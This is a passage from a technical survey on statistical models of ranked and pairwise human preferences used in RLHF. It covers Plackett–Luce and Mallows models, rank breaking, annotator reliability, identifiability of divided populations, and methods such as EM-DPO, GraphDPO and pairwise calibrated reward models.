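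$$P(a\succ b\succ c)=\frac{w_a}{w_a+w_b+w_c}\cdot\frac{w_b}{w_b+w_c}.$$

The Plackett–Luce model describes a ranking as if the annotator picked a favorite with probability proportional to its weight, then repeated the process with the remaining items. If a, b and c have weights 4, 2 and 1, the probability of a ≻ b ≻ c is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 38.1%.

Under Plackett–Luce, the probabilities of most partial ballots are easy to compute. The probability of a top choice is the first fraction in the formula. For a ranked subset, the formula applies to the subset alone, because responses left off the list don't affect the odds between those on it. Two comparisons with no response in common are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Comparisons that share a response are harder because they generally aren't independent. For example, an annotator who prefers both a and c to b must rank b last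 of the three. This has probability 6/21, or 28.6%, whereas multiplying the probabilities of the two comparisons gives 22.2%.

Adding up the probabilities of all the complete rankings consistent with a partial ranking can take a long time. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, consider people who report which item is in a given position on their list. If an annotator puts nine responses above a tenth without ordering the nine, the sum for that ballot has 9! = 362,880 terms.

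Plackett–Luce's simplicity makes it handle near-identical responses poorly. Suppose two responses each have a 50% chance of being the favorite, and a developer adds a near-copy of the first. The model now gives each of the three a one-third chance, so the second response falls from 50% to 33%, even though most people who liked it best would still do so.

Normal noise may be more realistic, but it makes a ranking's probability an integral with one variable for each response. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, estimated such models by repeated random sampling. Normal noise fit election data and people's sushi rankings better than Plackett–Luce did, except when the sample was too small. Their method also accepts ballots that rank only a few alternatives, by assuming the voter puts all the others lower. This assumption is reasonable for an annotator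 who saw the whole list and named the best three, but wrong for one who saw only three responses.

### Distance-based models

Colin Mallows took a different approach in 1957. His model has no scores. It has a central ranking $\sigma_0$, and other rankings become less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(\sigma)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma_0)}}{Z}.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between rankings, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\phi$ measures how much people vary. When $\phi$ is near 0, almost everyone reports the central ranking, and when it is 1, all rankings are equally likely. The usual choice of $d$ is Kendall's distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. With $\phi=1/2$, each reversed pair halves the probability.

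The table compares this model, with a ≻ b ≻ c as the central ranking, to Plackett–Luce with weights 4, 2 and 1.

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Mallows, φ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The two models differ only for people whose favorite is b. Those people prefer a to c by 4 to 1 under Plackett–Luce and by 2 to 1 under Mallows.

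Under the Mallows model with Kendall's distance, the probability of a top choice is easy to compute because it shrinks by a factor of $\phi$ with each place in the central ranking. The probability of a partial ranking or a pairwise comparison is harder to compute because it can depend on responses the annotator never judged. In the example, 66.7% of people agree with the central ranking on two adjacent responses, but 76.2% agree when one other response ranks between them. Adding a response that ranks between two others can therefore change the predicted vote on that pair, which makes little sense when the list is an arbitrary sample from a language model.

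Overlapping pairs are the hardest case. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) has to count the complete rankings that fit a person's comparisons, and no fast general method for doing this is known. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) instead repeatedly fills in the unreported part of each ranking at random, which works for top choices, comparisons and ranks missing by chance.

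The choice of distance can change the winner. The best-fitting central ranking is the Kemeny ranking under Kendall's distance and the Borda order under the sum of squared differences in position. If 60% of voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 35% rank b ≻ c ≻ a and 5% rank c ≻ b ≻ a, Kendall's distance puts a first and the sum of squared differences puts b first.

*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied the Mallows model to language-model training. It gives each prompt its own $\phi$ because people should agree more about 1 + 1 than about the best American city to live in. Its version of DPO multiplies the gap between two responses by $-2\log\phi$, which is 1.39 for $\phi=0.5$ and 0.21 for $\phi=0.9$, so comparisons on divisive prompts count for less. Adding this to another training method raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model by nearly 2%. However, *MallowsPO* estimates $\phi$ from the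 uncertainty in a language model's output, not from measured human disagreement. That uncertainty can be low on a question that divides people, as Zhang and Milli's survey suggests for religion and tradition.

### Why splitting a ranking changes the model

InstructGPT's developers avoided these models by splitting each ranking into pairs and treating them as separate comparisons. If a, b and c have weights 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and a beats c are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. Their product is 16/45, or 35.6%, whereas Plackett–Luce gives the ranking a, b, c a probability of 38.1%.

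Some of the difference comes from cycles. If the three comparisons are independent, cycles such as a over b, b over c and c over a, which no ranking can contain, have a total probability of 8/45 (17.8%). Excluding them and rescaling the rest raises the probability of a ≻ b ≻ c to 16/37 (43.2%). This is the Babington-Smith model, which Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*. It also differs from Plackett–Luce, and it changes the original pairwise probabilities, so a now beats b 70.3% of the time.

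Under the Plackett–Luce model, an annotator forms one impression of each response and sorts the responses accordingly, while under independent comparisons the annotator forms new impressions for every pair. Developers could test which model is closer to how people judge by asking them about all three pairs of three responses separately and counting the cycles, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

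Splitting rankings into pairs can still give consistent estimates of the scores, meaning that they approach the true values as the number of ballots grows. Under Plackett–Luce, a ranks above b in two thirds of complete rankings, as Bradley–Terry predicts for those weights, and its predictions for the other pairs also match. The true scores therefore fit every pair's share, even though the pairs from one ballot are not independent.

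This argument fails when the annotator's answer determines which pairs the dataset contains. The table shows the weights that Bradley–Terry training would produce from unlimited rankings if the true weights were 4, 2 and 1.

| Pairs kept from each ranking of three | Weights recovered |
|---|---|
| All three | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| The best against each of the others | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 5.8 : 2.1 : 1 |
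| The best against the worst | 8 : 2.4 : 1 |

Building on earlier work by Azari Soufiani and others, Khetan and Oh identify the safe pairs. A response is a separator if the ballot ranks every other response above or below it, with at least one below. A pair is safe if it compares a separator with a response below it, and all pairs from the same separator must have equal weight. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves the matching condition for complete rankings, where a consistent split must compare a chosen position with every lower one. The rule is specific to Plackett–Luce.

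The rule favors annotation formats that ask for the best response. An annotator who picks the best of four, as in Community Alignment, provides three pairs that can be used without biasing the estimated scores. Also picking the worst gives two more pairs, but including them does bias the estimates. The last row of the table shows a common shortcut. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) notes that many academic projects score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and lowest. If the reward model's scores contain Plackett–Luce noise, this exaggerates the differences between responses, though in this example it preserves their order.

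### Theory and experiments on ranked lists

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compared using the full likelihood of each ranking with splitting the ranking into pairs. They assumed that rankings follow Plackett–Luce and that rewards are linear in known features, and proved that both methods' estimates converge on the true reward. The full likelihood is more precise in large samples. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, its advantage was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four.

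The full likelihood has a modest advantage. For lists of four equally good responses, the split needs about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision, and for lists of nine it needs about 14% more. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, extended the theory to lists of different lengths and to data in which some items appear much more often than others. They present the choice as a trade-off between precision and computing time.

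Zhu and colleagues also found that a rarely compared response can get too high a score by chance, a problem that rankings don't solve. In one example with four responses, always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward therefore gives a result well below the best possible, however much data there is. Lowering the scores of responses with little data fixes this.

#### Training language models directly on lists

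Tang and Feng used such likelihoods in DPO. In their Plackett–Luce version for a single favorite, the loss is the negative logarithm of the favorite's share of the total weight. They also derived losses for a ranked top few and for a Mallows-type model that uses a distance other than Kendall's. They tested the methods on three open models with 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters, and report that the methods consistently outperformed competing ones on two public benchmarks of response quality. The Mallows-type version did well even with ordinary pairs, so the gains don't come only from longer ballots.

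Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, allow ballots with ties and gaps. Their method, GraphDPO, compares each response with all the responses ranked strictly below it, using the loss

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\ \text{below}\ i}e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score that DPO derives from the language model's probabilities. Tied or incomparable responses are never compared with each other. The tie models of Rao–Kupper and Davidson pull tied responses' scores together, whereas GraphDPO draws no conclusion from a tie, which seems safer when nobody knows the reason for it.

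Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight responses per prompt. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, and on APPS, a programming test.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the best and worst response | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| PRO, Plackett–Luce on a strict list | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| LiPO, another method for strict lists | 89.65% | 85.40% | 68.96% |
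| SWEPO, which contrasts groups of responses | 91.29% | 85.00% | 67.38% |
| GraphDPO | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |

Adding a verified solution to each list raised GraphDPO's results further, to 92.75%, 88.87% and 73.76%. Without verified solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.78% with two responses per prompt to 92.04% with four, but only to 92.42% with eight.

These gains are weak evidence about human rankings, because a program produced the labels by checking answers or running tests. On the mathematics tests, each response was either right or wrong, so a strict ranking had to put equally correct responses in an arbitrary order, and GraphDPO's advantage came from not doing so. Even on APPS, only 17.8% of prompts produced three or more levels of quality. The DPO baseline used one of the 28 possible pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how well DPO would do with all of them.

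GraphDPO's loss is also not an exact Plackett–Luce likelihood when there are ties. If a and b tie above c, it treats "a over c" and "b over c" as independent, the same split that turned 4 : 2 : 1 into 5.8 : 2.1 : 1. This hardly matters when the goal is to make right answers more likely than wrong ones, but it could matter for human ballots, where the size of the gap between two scores affects what users see.

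### When position determines what annotators report

The sum over complete rankings is correct only if an annotator's ranking doesn't affect which part of it they report. But people tend to comment on what they love or hate and skip what they feel less strongly about. Suppose annotators rank items a, b and c according to a Plackett–Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1, but report only their first and second choices, in order. Then a beats c in 66.7% of the recorded comparisons between them, although 80% of annotators prefer a to c.

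Migali and colleagues designed a method for such data, called PIRATE. It counts how often each response beats each other response, and ranks one above the other once the evidence for a majority is strong enough. It then fills in the remaining pairs by transitivity. Because the method relies on which response wins each pair and not on the size of the win, distorted shares don't harm the ranking as long as the majority still favors the right response.

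The experiments compared PIRATE with three standard methods, using only data simulated from Plackett–Luce: Borda count, a method based on random walks, and a Plackett–Luce fit to pairs. With ten items and randomly chosen pairs, the four methods did about equally well. In tests with 15 items and up to 10 million ballots that ordered only the top three and the bottom three, only PIRATE found the true ranking.

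Its guarantee depends on a condition called complete consensus. There must be one order such that, if x comes before y in it, any ranking with x ahead of y is at least as common as the same ranking with x and y swapped. The 60/35/5 electorate fails this condition. The order would have to be the most common ranking, a ≻ b ≻ c, but nobody reports a ≻ c ≻ b, while 35% report b ≻ c ≻ a, which is the same ranking with a and b swapped. Migali and colleagues prove that without complete consensus, two different true orders can produce identical data.

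### One true order or several

All these models build on an idea from Condorcet. He assumed that a correct ranking exists and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, greater than one half. Voting is then a way to estimate the correct ranking, and Kemeny's rule returns the most likely one.

The 60/35/5 electorate illustrates the problems that arise when voters have different preferences. The table gives the best fit of a single Plackett–Luce model to their complete rankings.

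| Response | Share who rank it first | Plackett–Luce prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 34% |
| b | 35% | 51% |
| c | 5% | 15% |

Even when fitted to every voter's complete ranking, the model predicts the wrong favorite. It scores b about 0.40 points above a, compared with 0.22 when the same rankings are split into pairs, so using the full likelihood makes this error worse.

One can also read the random scores as real differences between people, as economists do when they model what shoppers buy. This is a fairer description, but Plackett–Luce still draws each response's noise independently. Among these voters, everyone who prefers b to a also prefers c to a because they share a view, and independent noise can't represent that connection.

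A mixture model can. It supposes that the population contains several groups, each with its own weights or central ranking:

$$P(\sigma)=\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,P_g(\sigma),$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the share of people in group $g$. Three groups, each with very little noise, would match this electorate almost perfectly. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) gives a consistent method for estimating two groups from complete rankings, and *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the approach to some partial ballots, such as a ranked top two combined with pairwise comparisons. The Bayesian Mallows method from 2014 can also sort people into groups.

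Adding groups to a mixture model always improves its fit to existing data, so the modeler has to decide how many to use, and the groups need not correspond to real communities. A mixture also produces several rankings, but training requires one reward, so developers have to choose how to weight the groups or whether to train more than one model.

### Annotator reliability

Some annotators are careless, and a reliability model can give them less influence by estimating each annotator's reliability along with the scores. In a simple version, annotator $j$ prefers the first response with probability $\sigma\big(\lambda_j(r_1-r_2)\big)$. An annotator with a large $\lambda_j$ nearly always picks the higher-scoring response, while one with $\lambda_j=0$ picks at random. The fit alternates between estimating the scores from the weighted answers and estimating each annotator's reliability from how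 well their answers match the scores.

The second step can't distinguish careless annotators from annotators with different values. Suppose 60 annotators belong to one camp and 40 to another, and the camps agree on half the questions. The fitted scores follow the larger camp. Members of the smaller camp then match the scores half the time, as they would by flipping coins, so their weight falls to zero.

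Camps that mostly agree have a milder version of the problem. Suppose they agree on 80% of questions and everyone presses the wrong button 5% of the time. Members of the larger camp match the consensus 95% of the time, and members of the smaller camp 77%. The standard weight for the vote of an annotator who is right with probability $q$ is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 2.94 for the larger camp and 1.21 for the smaller. The smaller camp's share of the total weight drops from 40% to about 21%, so it can lose even when most annotators agree with it. If all 40 of its members and 15 from the larger camp prefer b to a, b has 55% of the votes but only 41% of the weight.

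Developers often have too little data to tell genuine disagreement from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people judged whether each social media post was hateful, offensive or neither. With only three annotators, a 2–1 split could mean that the dissenter draws the line elsewhere or misread the post. The paper suggests that RLHF reward models have a similar problem with contested judgments, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

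A fairer measure of reliability is how often annotators repeat their own answers. In the example, people in both camps would do so about 90% of the time, so both would keep their full weight. Removing inconsistent annotators might still shift the average rating, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that they tended to give lower harm ratings. But the study also found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so the removal might not exclude a recognizable group.

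*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) poses design questions for developers, including whether to remove annotators who give many unexpected answers. It finds that developers' technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

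## How many answers per person reveal disagreement

Suppose a developer wants to model a divided population and can hire any number of people, but can ask each of them only one or two questions. No individual's preferences will be clear, but the answers may still show how the population divides. This depends on how many answers each person gives and whether the dataset records which answers came from the same person.

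Most work on this question uses the linear model, in which people weight a response's features differently. Without some such structure, even exact data on every pair can leave it unclear which response most people like best.

### One comparison per person

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, need only two lines to prove that one comparison per person is not enough, even in the linear model. Suppose half the population has the weights β, the other half has the opposite weights −β, and each person answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If one response scores z points above another for the first half, it scores z points below for the second half. The share of people who choose it is

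$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-z)=\tfrac12.$$

Every pair splits evenly, whatever β is. A population that divides over how formal responses should be produces the same data as one that divides over how long they should be, or one with no preferences at all.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, distinguishes strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, from generic identifiability, which allows vanishingly rare ones. This distinction affects whether a seemingly unusual case, such as an even split between exact opposites, matters. The survey reports that Zhao and Xia proved in 2019 that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not identifiable.

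The problem also affects uneven splits. Two people with opposite weights cancel out on every question, so replacing them with a different pair of opposites changes none of the vote shares. At best, single comparisons show how many more people hold a given set of weights than hold the opposite set. For example, supporters of long responses might outnumber supporters of short ones by 10% of the population. The split could be 55% to 45%, or it could be 10% to nothing, with the other 90% evenly divided over formality.

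### One choice among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues' solution is to have each person pick the best of three responses. They rely on a theorem from economics, proved for models of what shoppers buy in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012). If the theorem's conditions hold and the number of people is unlimited, one such choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights.

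Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have the values −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, length. Each person chooses by the Plackett–Luce formula, using their own weight on length.

| Weights on length | Share preferring either response in any pair | Best of three: short, medium, long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| +1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 38%, 24%, 38% |
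| +2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |

The comparisons are the same in all three populations, but the medium response gets fewer first choices as the division deepens.

A short calculation shows why a third option makes the difference. Take n responses with identical features, then raise one feature of one response by a small amount t. If b is a person's weight on that feature, the share of people who choose the changed response is

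$$\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\mathbb{E}[b]\,t+\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2n^3}\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]\,t^2+\cdots$$

A developer needs the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, to calculate the variance. With two responses, the coefficients of $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ and all higher even powers are zero. With three responses, the coefficient of $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ is 1/27.

The theorem has four conditions:

- Very large weights must be rare enough for the distribution's moments (its mean, average square, average cube and so on) to determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
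- Each response's features must be able to vary a little in every direction around zero.
- People's weights must be unrelated to the features of the responses they see.
- Each person must choose from at least three responses.

Fox and colleagues needed only small variations in the features, while related work had relied on extreme ones. But the second condition is still hard to meet with text, because a developer can't adjust one feature of a response while holding hundreds of others fixed. The third fails when annotators write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic's early data, since people who care about politics will ask about politics. The model must also describe correctly how people choose. If many people dislike medium-length responses, a model with length as its only feature will misrepresent this as a division between people who prefer long responses and people who prefer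 short ones.

Community Alignment already meets the fourth condition, because its annotators pick the best of four responses. But developers have to keep each choice as a single pick from four. If they split the choices in the table's last row into pairs of winner and loser, the long and short responses each beat the medium one in 79% of the recorded pairs. A reward model would learn that the medium response is worse than both, although half the population prefers it to the long one and half prefers it to the short one.

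### Learning a model for each type

To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO, which sorts annotators into types and trains a language model for each type. EM stands for expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a number of types, K, make K copies of the language model and assume at first that all types are equally common.
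2. For each annotator, calculate the probability that they belong to each type.
3. Set each type's share of the population to the average of those probabilities.
4. Train each type's model with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by their probability of belonging to that type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The experiments used five rounds.

The probability in step 2 that annotator i belongs to type k is

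$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the type's current share and $P_k$ is the probability that its model gives to each of the annotator's choices. Suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator makes a choice to which the first type's model gives 80% and the second's gives 40%. The annotator then has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type. If two more choices have probabilities of 70% and 60% under the first model and 50% each under the second, the chance rises to 77%. The product runs over all of one person's answers, so the algorithm needs to know which answers came from the same person.

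The researchers tested the effect of offering a third option, using simulated people of three personality types, which made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. The second type's weights were the opposite of the first's, as in the two-line proof. Each person chose once between two or three short phrases. For each type, the table shows how often the best of the trained models predicted that type's preferences.

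| Method | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option improved accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, and slightly reduced it for the third type. The gains are modest and close less than half of the gap to the results with known types. If the accuracies were computed on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, each has a standard error of about three points. Some of the gain may also come from having more data, since a choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two, but that wouldn't explain the loss for the third type.

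In another test, 1,500 simulated people from four countries each answered 32 two-option questions based on opinion polls. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% across the countries, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model, but EM-DPO favored the preferred answers by wider margins.

### Two comparisons per person

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* also uses two-option questions and examines how many each person has to answer. Each voter has a unit vector of weights θ and values a response with features φ at θ·φ. In the main version, voters always pick the response they value more, but the results extend to Bradley–Terry answers. The developer can ask about any direction q, meaning any difference in features between two responses.

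#### The average voter

One comparison per voter is enough to find the average of the voters' weights. If the developer draws directions at random, the ones that a particular voter favors fill the half of the space that faces θ. Their sideways parts cancel out, so their average points along θ. Averages add up across people, so the same calculation works when each direction goes to a different voter:

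$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]=\frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\cdot q\ge 0\}\,q\big],\qquad c_d\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}},$$

where d is the number of features and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the voter favors q and 0 otherwise. The average value of a response is $\mathbb{E}[\theta]\cdot\phi$, so this is all a developer needs to find the response with the highest average value. The number of voters needed grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, where ε is the permitted error. With 768 features, a typical error of 0.1 takes about 240,000 voters by direct calculation. That error matters more when voters disagree, because their average vector is then short.

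A response's average value doesn't show how divisive it is. Suppose half of a population likes formality, the other half dislikes it just as strongly, and nobody cares about length. A very formal response and a long one then both have an average value of zero, but half the population dislikes the formal one. A developer who wants to avoid responses that many people dislike needs to know the variance, which can't be estimated from one comparison per person.

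#### The variance and the rest of the distribution

Suppose response A is formal and of medium length, B is casual and short, and C is casual and long. In one population, half the people prefer formal responses and half prefer casual ones. In another, half prefer shorter responses and half prefer longer ones. People in both populations choose at random when they are indifferent.

| | Divided over formality | Divided over length |
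|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to both B and C | 50% | 0% |

In the first population, the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer A to C, while in the second they are different people. The difference appears only when the same person makes both comparisons and the dataset links the two answers.

In general, two comparisons per voter determine the second moment, which gives the variance of any response's value. The number of voters needed again grows roughly in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, though with a larger constant. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per voter determine the whole distribution. One answer per voter is enough to determine all its odd moments. Each even moment is an average of products that split into two odd parts, and a voter's two answers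 supply one part each.

Learning the whole distribution this way could take an enormous number of voters. The paper's upper bound on the number needed for the kth moment grows in proportion to $(d+1)^{3k+2}/\varepsilon^2$. With ten features, the numerator for the fourth moment is about 400 trillion. Better methods may need far fewer voters, but for now the realistic goal is to estimate the variance rather than the full distribution.

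#### Strong preferences

One graded comparison per voter also determines the whole distribution. Each voter is asked whether they prefer the first response by more than some threshold. In the population divided over formality, ordinary comparisons would split evenly whether two responses differ only in formality or only in length. Graded comparisons distinguish these cases, because half the voters strongly prefer the more formal response, while nobody strongly prefers either response when only length differs.

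This method works for almost every threshold, and for any threshold between 0 and 1 if the developer needs only the mean and variance. But it assumes that everyone means the same thing by a strong preference. Annotators from HelpSteer3's two vendors used its strength scale quite differently, so a developer could mistake different rating habits for different values. The paper also leaves open how many voters the method needs.

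All these results depend on the developer being able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. The paper lists learning from a restricted set of questions as an important open problem.

### More options or more questions

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend more options per question, while *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* recommends more questions per person. For people who answer without error, both provide the same kind of evidence. Someone who picks A from A, B and C effectively makes two linked comparisons in a single answer, preferring A to B and A to C, so the share who pick A is the last row of the table above.

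Noisy answers have the same property. If a person compares two responses that differ by a small amount t on one feature, and does this for two different prompts, the chance that both answers favor the higher value is

$$\frac14+\frac14\,\mathbb{E}[b]\,t+\frac1{16}\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]\,t^2+\cdots$$

on average across the population. The average squared weight appears here too, as it did for a choice among three.

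Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary preferences can't reveal the distribution when each person gives one answer, but they go too far when they write that this holds for any finite number of answers per person. They also show that a developer can work out an individual's weights from comparisons that cover every feature, but object that this takes too many questions. That is true, but a developer can learn how a population divides without learning any one person's weights.

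The two designs can require very different numbers of people. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish the population in which half the people have a weight of +1 on length and half have −1 from one that doesn't care about length. If each person chose among the short, medium and long responses, the developer would need about 110 people for the expected difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If each person instead compared a long response with a short one for two different prompts, about 12 people would be enough, because 79% would favor the same length both times, compared with 50% in the population that doesn't care about length.

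Rankings of three or more responses contain this evidence as well, but InstructGPT's method can't use it, because it splits each ranking into pairs.

### Without the linear model

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that anonymous comparisons alone can't generally show which response has the higher average reward, even with only two types of people and two responses. The finding about the average voter is compatible with this because it relies on stronger assumptions. In the linear model, every voter's weights have length 1, so nobody cares more than anyone else overall, and questions in every direction show what each kind of voter cares about. The impossibility result allows any rewards at all, so a small group can care intensely about one pair of responses without this showing anywhere else in the data.

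In that setting, people have to answer the same question repeatedly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many repetitions it takes to rank language models by average utility. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular user prefers the first model's response on a given task. If each user answers $d$ times, the data determine only the population averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^d$. Average utility depends on the average of $\log(p/(1-p))$, which no polynomial in $p$ matches exactly. Two populations can therefore look identical after $d$ answers per user even though their average utilities rank the models in opposite orders.

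The largest difference in average utility that can stay hidden this way shrinks exponentially as d grows. To detect differences as small as Δ, the developer needs a number of repetitions per user and task that grows only as fast as log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of their methods stops after a random number of comparisons, and averaged between 1 and 2.24 per user and task in one set of simulations.

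The number of answers needed from each person also depends on how decisive people are. For Aiyer and Shao's random-stopping method, the bound on the error from stopping at ten answers is about 0.02 if people choose the best possible response over the worst 73% of the time. If they do so 99% of the time, the bound is still about 0.16 after 100 answers, because it takes many repetitions to tell a 98% chance from a 99% one. The theory assumes that people don't repeat answers from memory.

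### What annotator information makes possible

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* studies how much DPO improves when developers know more about who gave each answer. The goal is to train a single model that maximizes the average reward across types of people.

#### Linking two answers

The smallest useful addition is to record which pairs of answers came from the same person. The developer then trains a model to predict the chance that one person gives a particular pair of answers. Because the model learns from many different pairs of questions, it can also estimate how someone would answer the same question twice, without anyone having to do so.

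Suppose we estimate a 35% chance that a randomly chosen person, asked twice, would prefer the first response both times, and a 15% chance that they would prefer the first response and then the second. The chance that they prefer the first response on any one occasion is then 50%. If everyone had the same 50% chance, a person would choose the first response twice only 25% of the time. The extra 10 percentage points, or 0.10, are the variance in people's individual chances. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function at 50%, which is 1/16, gives an approximate variance of 1.6 in the reward gap between the responses. If the population consisted of two halves with equal and opposite reward gaps, the true variance would be about 2.2.

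In the corrected version of DPO, the predicted vote share is closer to 50% when people's rewards vary more, so the same observed vote share implies a larger average reward gap. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favored responses midway between what different types of people wanted, while the corrected version moved toward the responses with the highest average reward.

#### Hearing from every type

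With much richer data, DPO can learn the right model exactly. Suppose one representative of each type labels every pair, and let $z_u$ be the reward gap between the two responses for type u. The odds that all the representatives choose the first response, rather than all choosing the second, are

$$\frac{\prod_u\sigma(z_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(-z_u)}=e^{\sum_u z_u}.$$

The logarithm of these odds is the average reward gap, which the developer wants to know, multiplied by the number of types. Training only on unanimous pairs, with the scale adjusted for the number of types, is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to the right model as the data grow.

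But this discards every pair on which the types disagree. If each representative is equally likely to choose either response, three types agree on 25% of pairs and ten types on 0.2%. The paper proves that with more than three types and Bradley–Terry answers, any consistent loss that works directly on the language model's probabilities must ignore the pairs with disagreement. Developers can use all the answers if they train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, but they then need to know each annotator's type and do more training.

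In a test with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers resampled the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. Real annotators with firm, opposing preferences might never agree, however often they were asked.

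### Matching disagreement without identities

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models without using annotator identities. The models have weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer a to b, the reward models that score a higher should have 70% of the weight. Developers can then train a language model on each reward model and either let users choose one or pick one at random for each request.

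The impossibility result applies to this approach too. Take two equally weighted reward models, one that favors formal responses and its exact opposite. They are perfectly calibrated for a population that divides evenly over formality, and also for one that divides evenly over length, because people in both populations split evenly on every pair of responses. The developer could offer formal and casual versions to users who disagree only about length. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the true distribution from such data is impossible, and aim for any set of reward models that matches the vote shares.

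The weaker goal still has some value. If 95% of people prefer b to c, then in every calibrated set, reward models with 95% of the weight rank b above c. A single ranking can't show whether 95% of people share a preference or only 51%.

A small set of reward models can be nearly calibrated. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error in each vote share would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 for 25 people. In practice the developer sees only vote shares, and finding a perfectly calibrated set from them is NP-hard, even for one prompt and exact shares. Halpern and colleagues instead add reward models one at a time, training each to correct the errors of those before it and then adjusting all the weights.

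They tested this on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair. Sets of two to four reward models often matched the vote shares in new data better than any single ranking could, and the gains leveled off at about six models. But a single ranking is a weak baseline, because it treats every vote as unanimous. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can directly predict a split vote, such as 70%, and the experiment doesn't compare the sets with one. The reward models in each set also ranked responses differently, but this doesn't show that their differences match those between people.

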